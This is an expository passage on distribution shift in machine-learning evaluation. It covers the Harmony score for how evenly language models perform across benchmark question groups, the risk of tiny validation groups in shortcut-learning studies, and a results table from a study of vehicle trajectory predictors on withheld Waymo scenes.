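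Tests of language models have a similar problem. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how evenly 36 open models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, perform across the parts of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They group questions on which a model gives similar probabilities to the possible answers. If group $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions and has accuracy $A_i$, it receives a weight

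$$p_i\propto w_i\exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{A_i-\bar A}{h}\Big)^2\Big),$$

where $\bar A$ is the overall accuracy and $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance from it. The score, called Harmony, is $-\sum_ip_i\log p_i$ divided by the logarithm of the number of groups. It is 1 when all the weights are equal.

When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed very similar questions, accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but it changed substantially, and often by a statistically significant amount, on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. A user whose questions fall into the groups in different proportions could see a similar change, because the assumption that the mixture stays the same would no longer hold. Larger models were not consistently more even across groups, since harmony, which measures this evenness, fell with size among Qwen and Llama models but rose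 among Gemma and OLMo models.

A benchmark can have a high Harmony score even when a model does poorly on one group. For example, if a model scores 100% on one group and 40% on another of equal size, both are 30 points from the average, so they have equal weights and Harmony is 1. The accuracy on each group is more informative than the Harmony score.

Accuracy by group is useful only if each group has enough examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares ways of correcting models that rely on shortcuts, mostly with only two validation examples in each minority group. Validation results overestimated test performance and sometimes favoured the wrong settings. Two examples are too few because a model that is right half the time on a group has a 25% chance of classifying both correctly. If a developer tries 20 settings that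 each produce such a model, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one model classifies both correctly is 99.7%.

### Predicting the paths of vehicles

Driving software has to predict where vehicles will go next. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, tested such predictors on about 45,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They withheld 15% of the scenes from training in four ways:

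- **Random:** scenes chosen at random, for comparison.
- **Background agents:** the scenes with the most road users that do not affect the vehicle's behaviour, with those road users removed.
- **Safety:** the scenes with the highest safety-relevance score, for example because several paths cross.
- **Road layout:** scenes from unusual groups of road maps, mostly straight roads.

Each model proposes six paths. The position error is the distance from the vehicle's true final position to the nearest endpoint of a proposed path. A predicted collision is a proposed path that comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. The table shows the percentage change from familiar to withheld scenes. The simple model uses only the vehicle's own past movement.

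| Withheld scenes | Simple model | AutoBot | SceneTransformer | Wayformer | MTR | Predicted collisions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Background agents | +12 | +27 | +23 | +21 | +21 | −22 |
| Safety | +3 | +21 | +8 | +11 | +11 | +26 |
| Road layout | −5 | +37 | +17 | +8 | +8 | −5 |

Some of the increases may arise because the withheld scenes are harder, and the simple model helps separate this from the effect of the shift. It receives no information about other road users, so removing them does not affect it. Its 12% increase with background agents must come from other differences between the scenes, which may account for around half of the other models' increases. The rest suggests that the other models are inconsistent, since removing irrelevant road users should not change their predictions. On the withheld road layouts, the simple model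 improved while the others got worse, so difficulty alone cannot explain their errors.

The safety scenes violate the overlap assumption. Training included no scene above the cut-off, so importance weighting could not have corrected for the shift. Position error rose by 11% on average and predicted collisions by 26%, so a developer who tracked only position error would have underestimated the change. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once for each way of withholding scenes, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They tested predictions on recorded scenes, not vehicles on the road, so the results do not show how often a worse prediction would lead to a worse driving decision.
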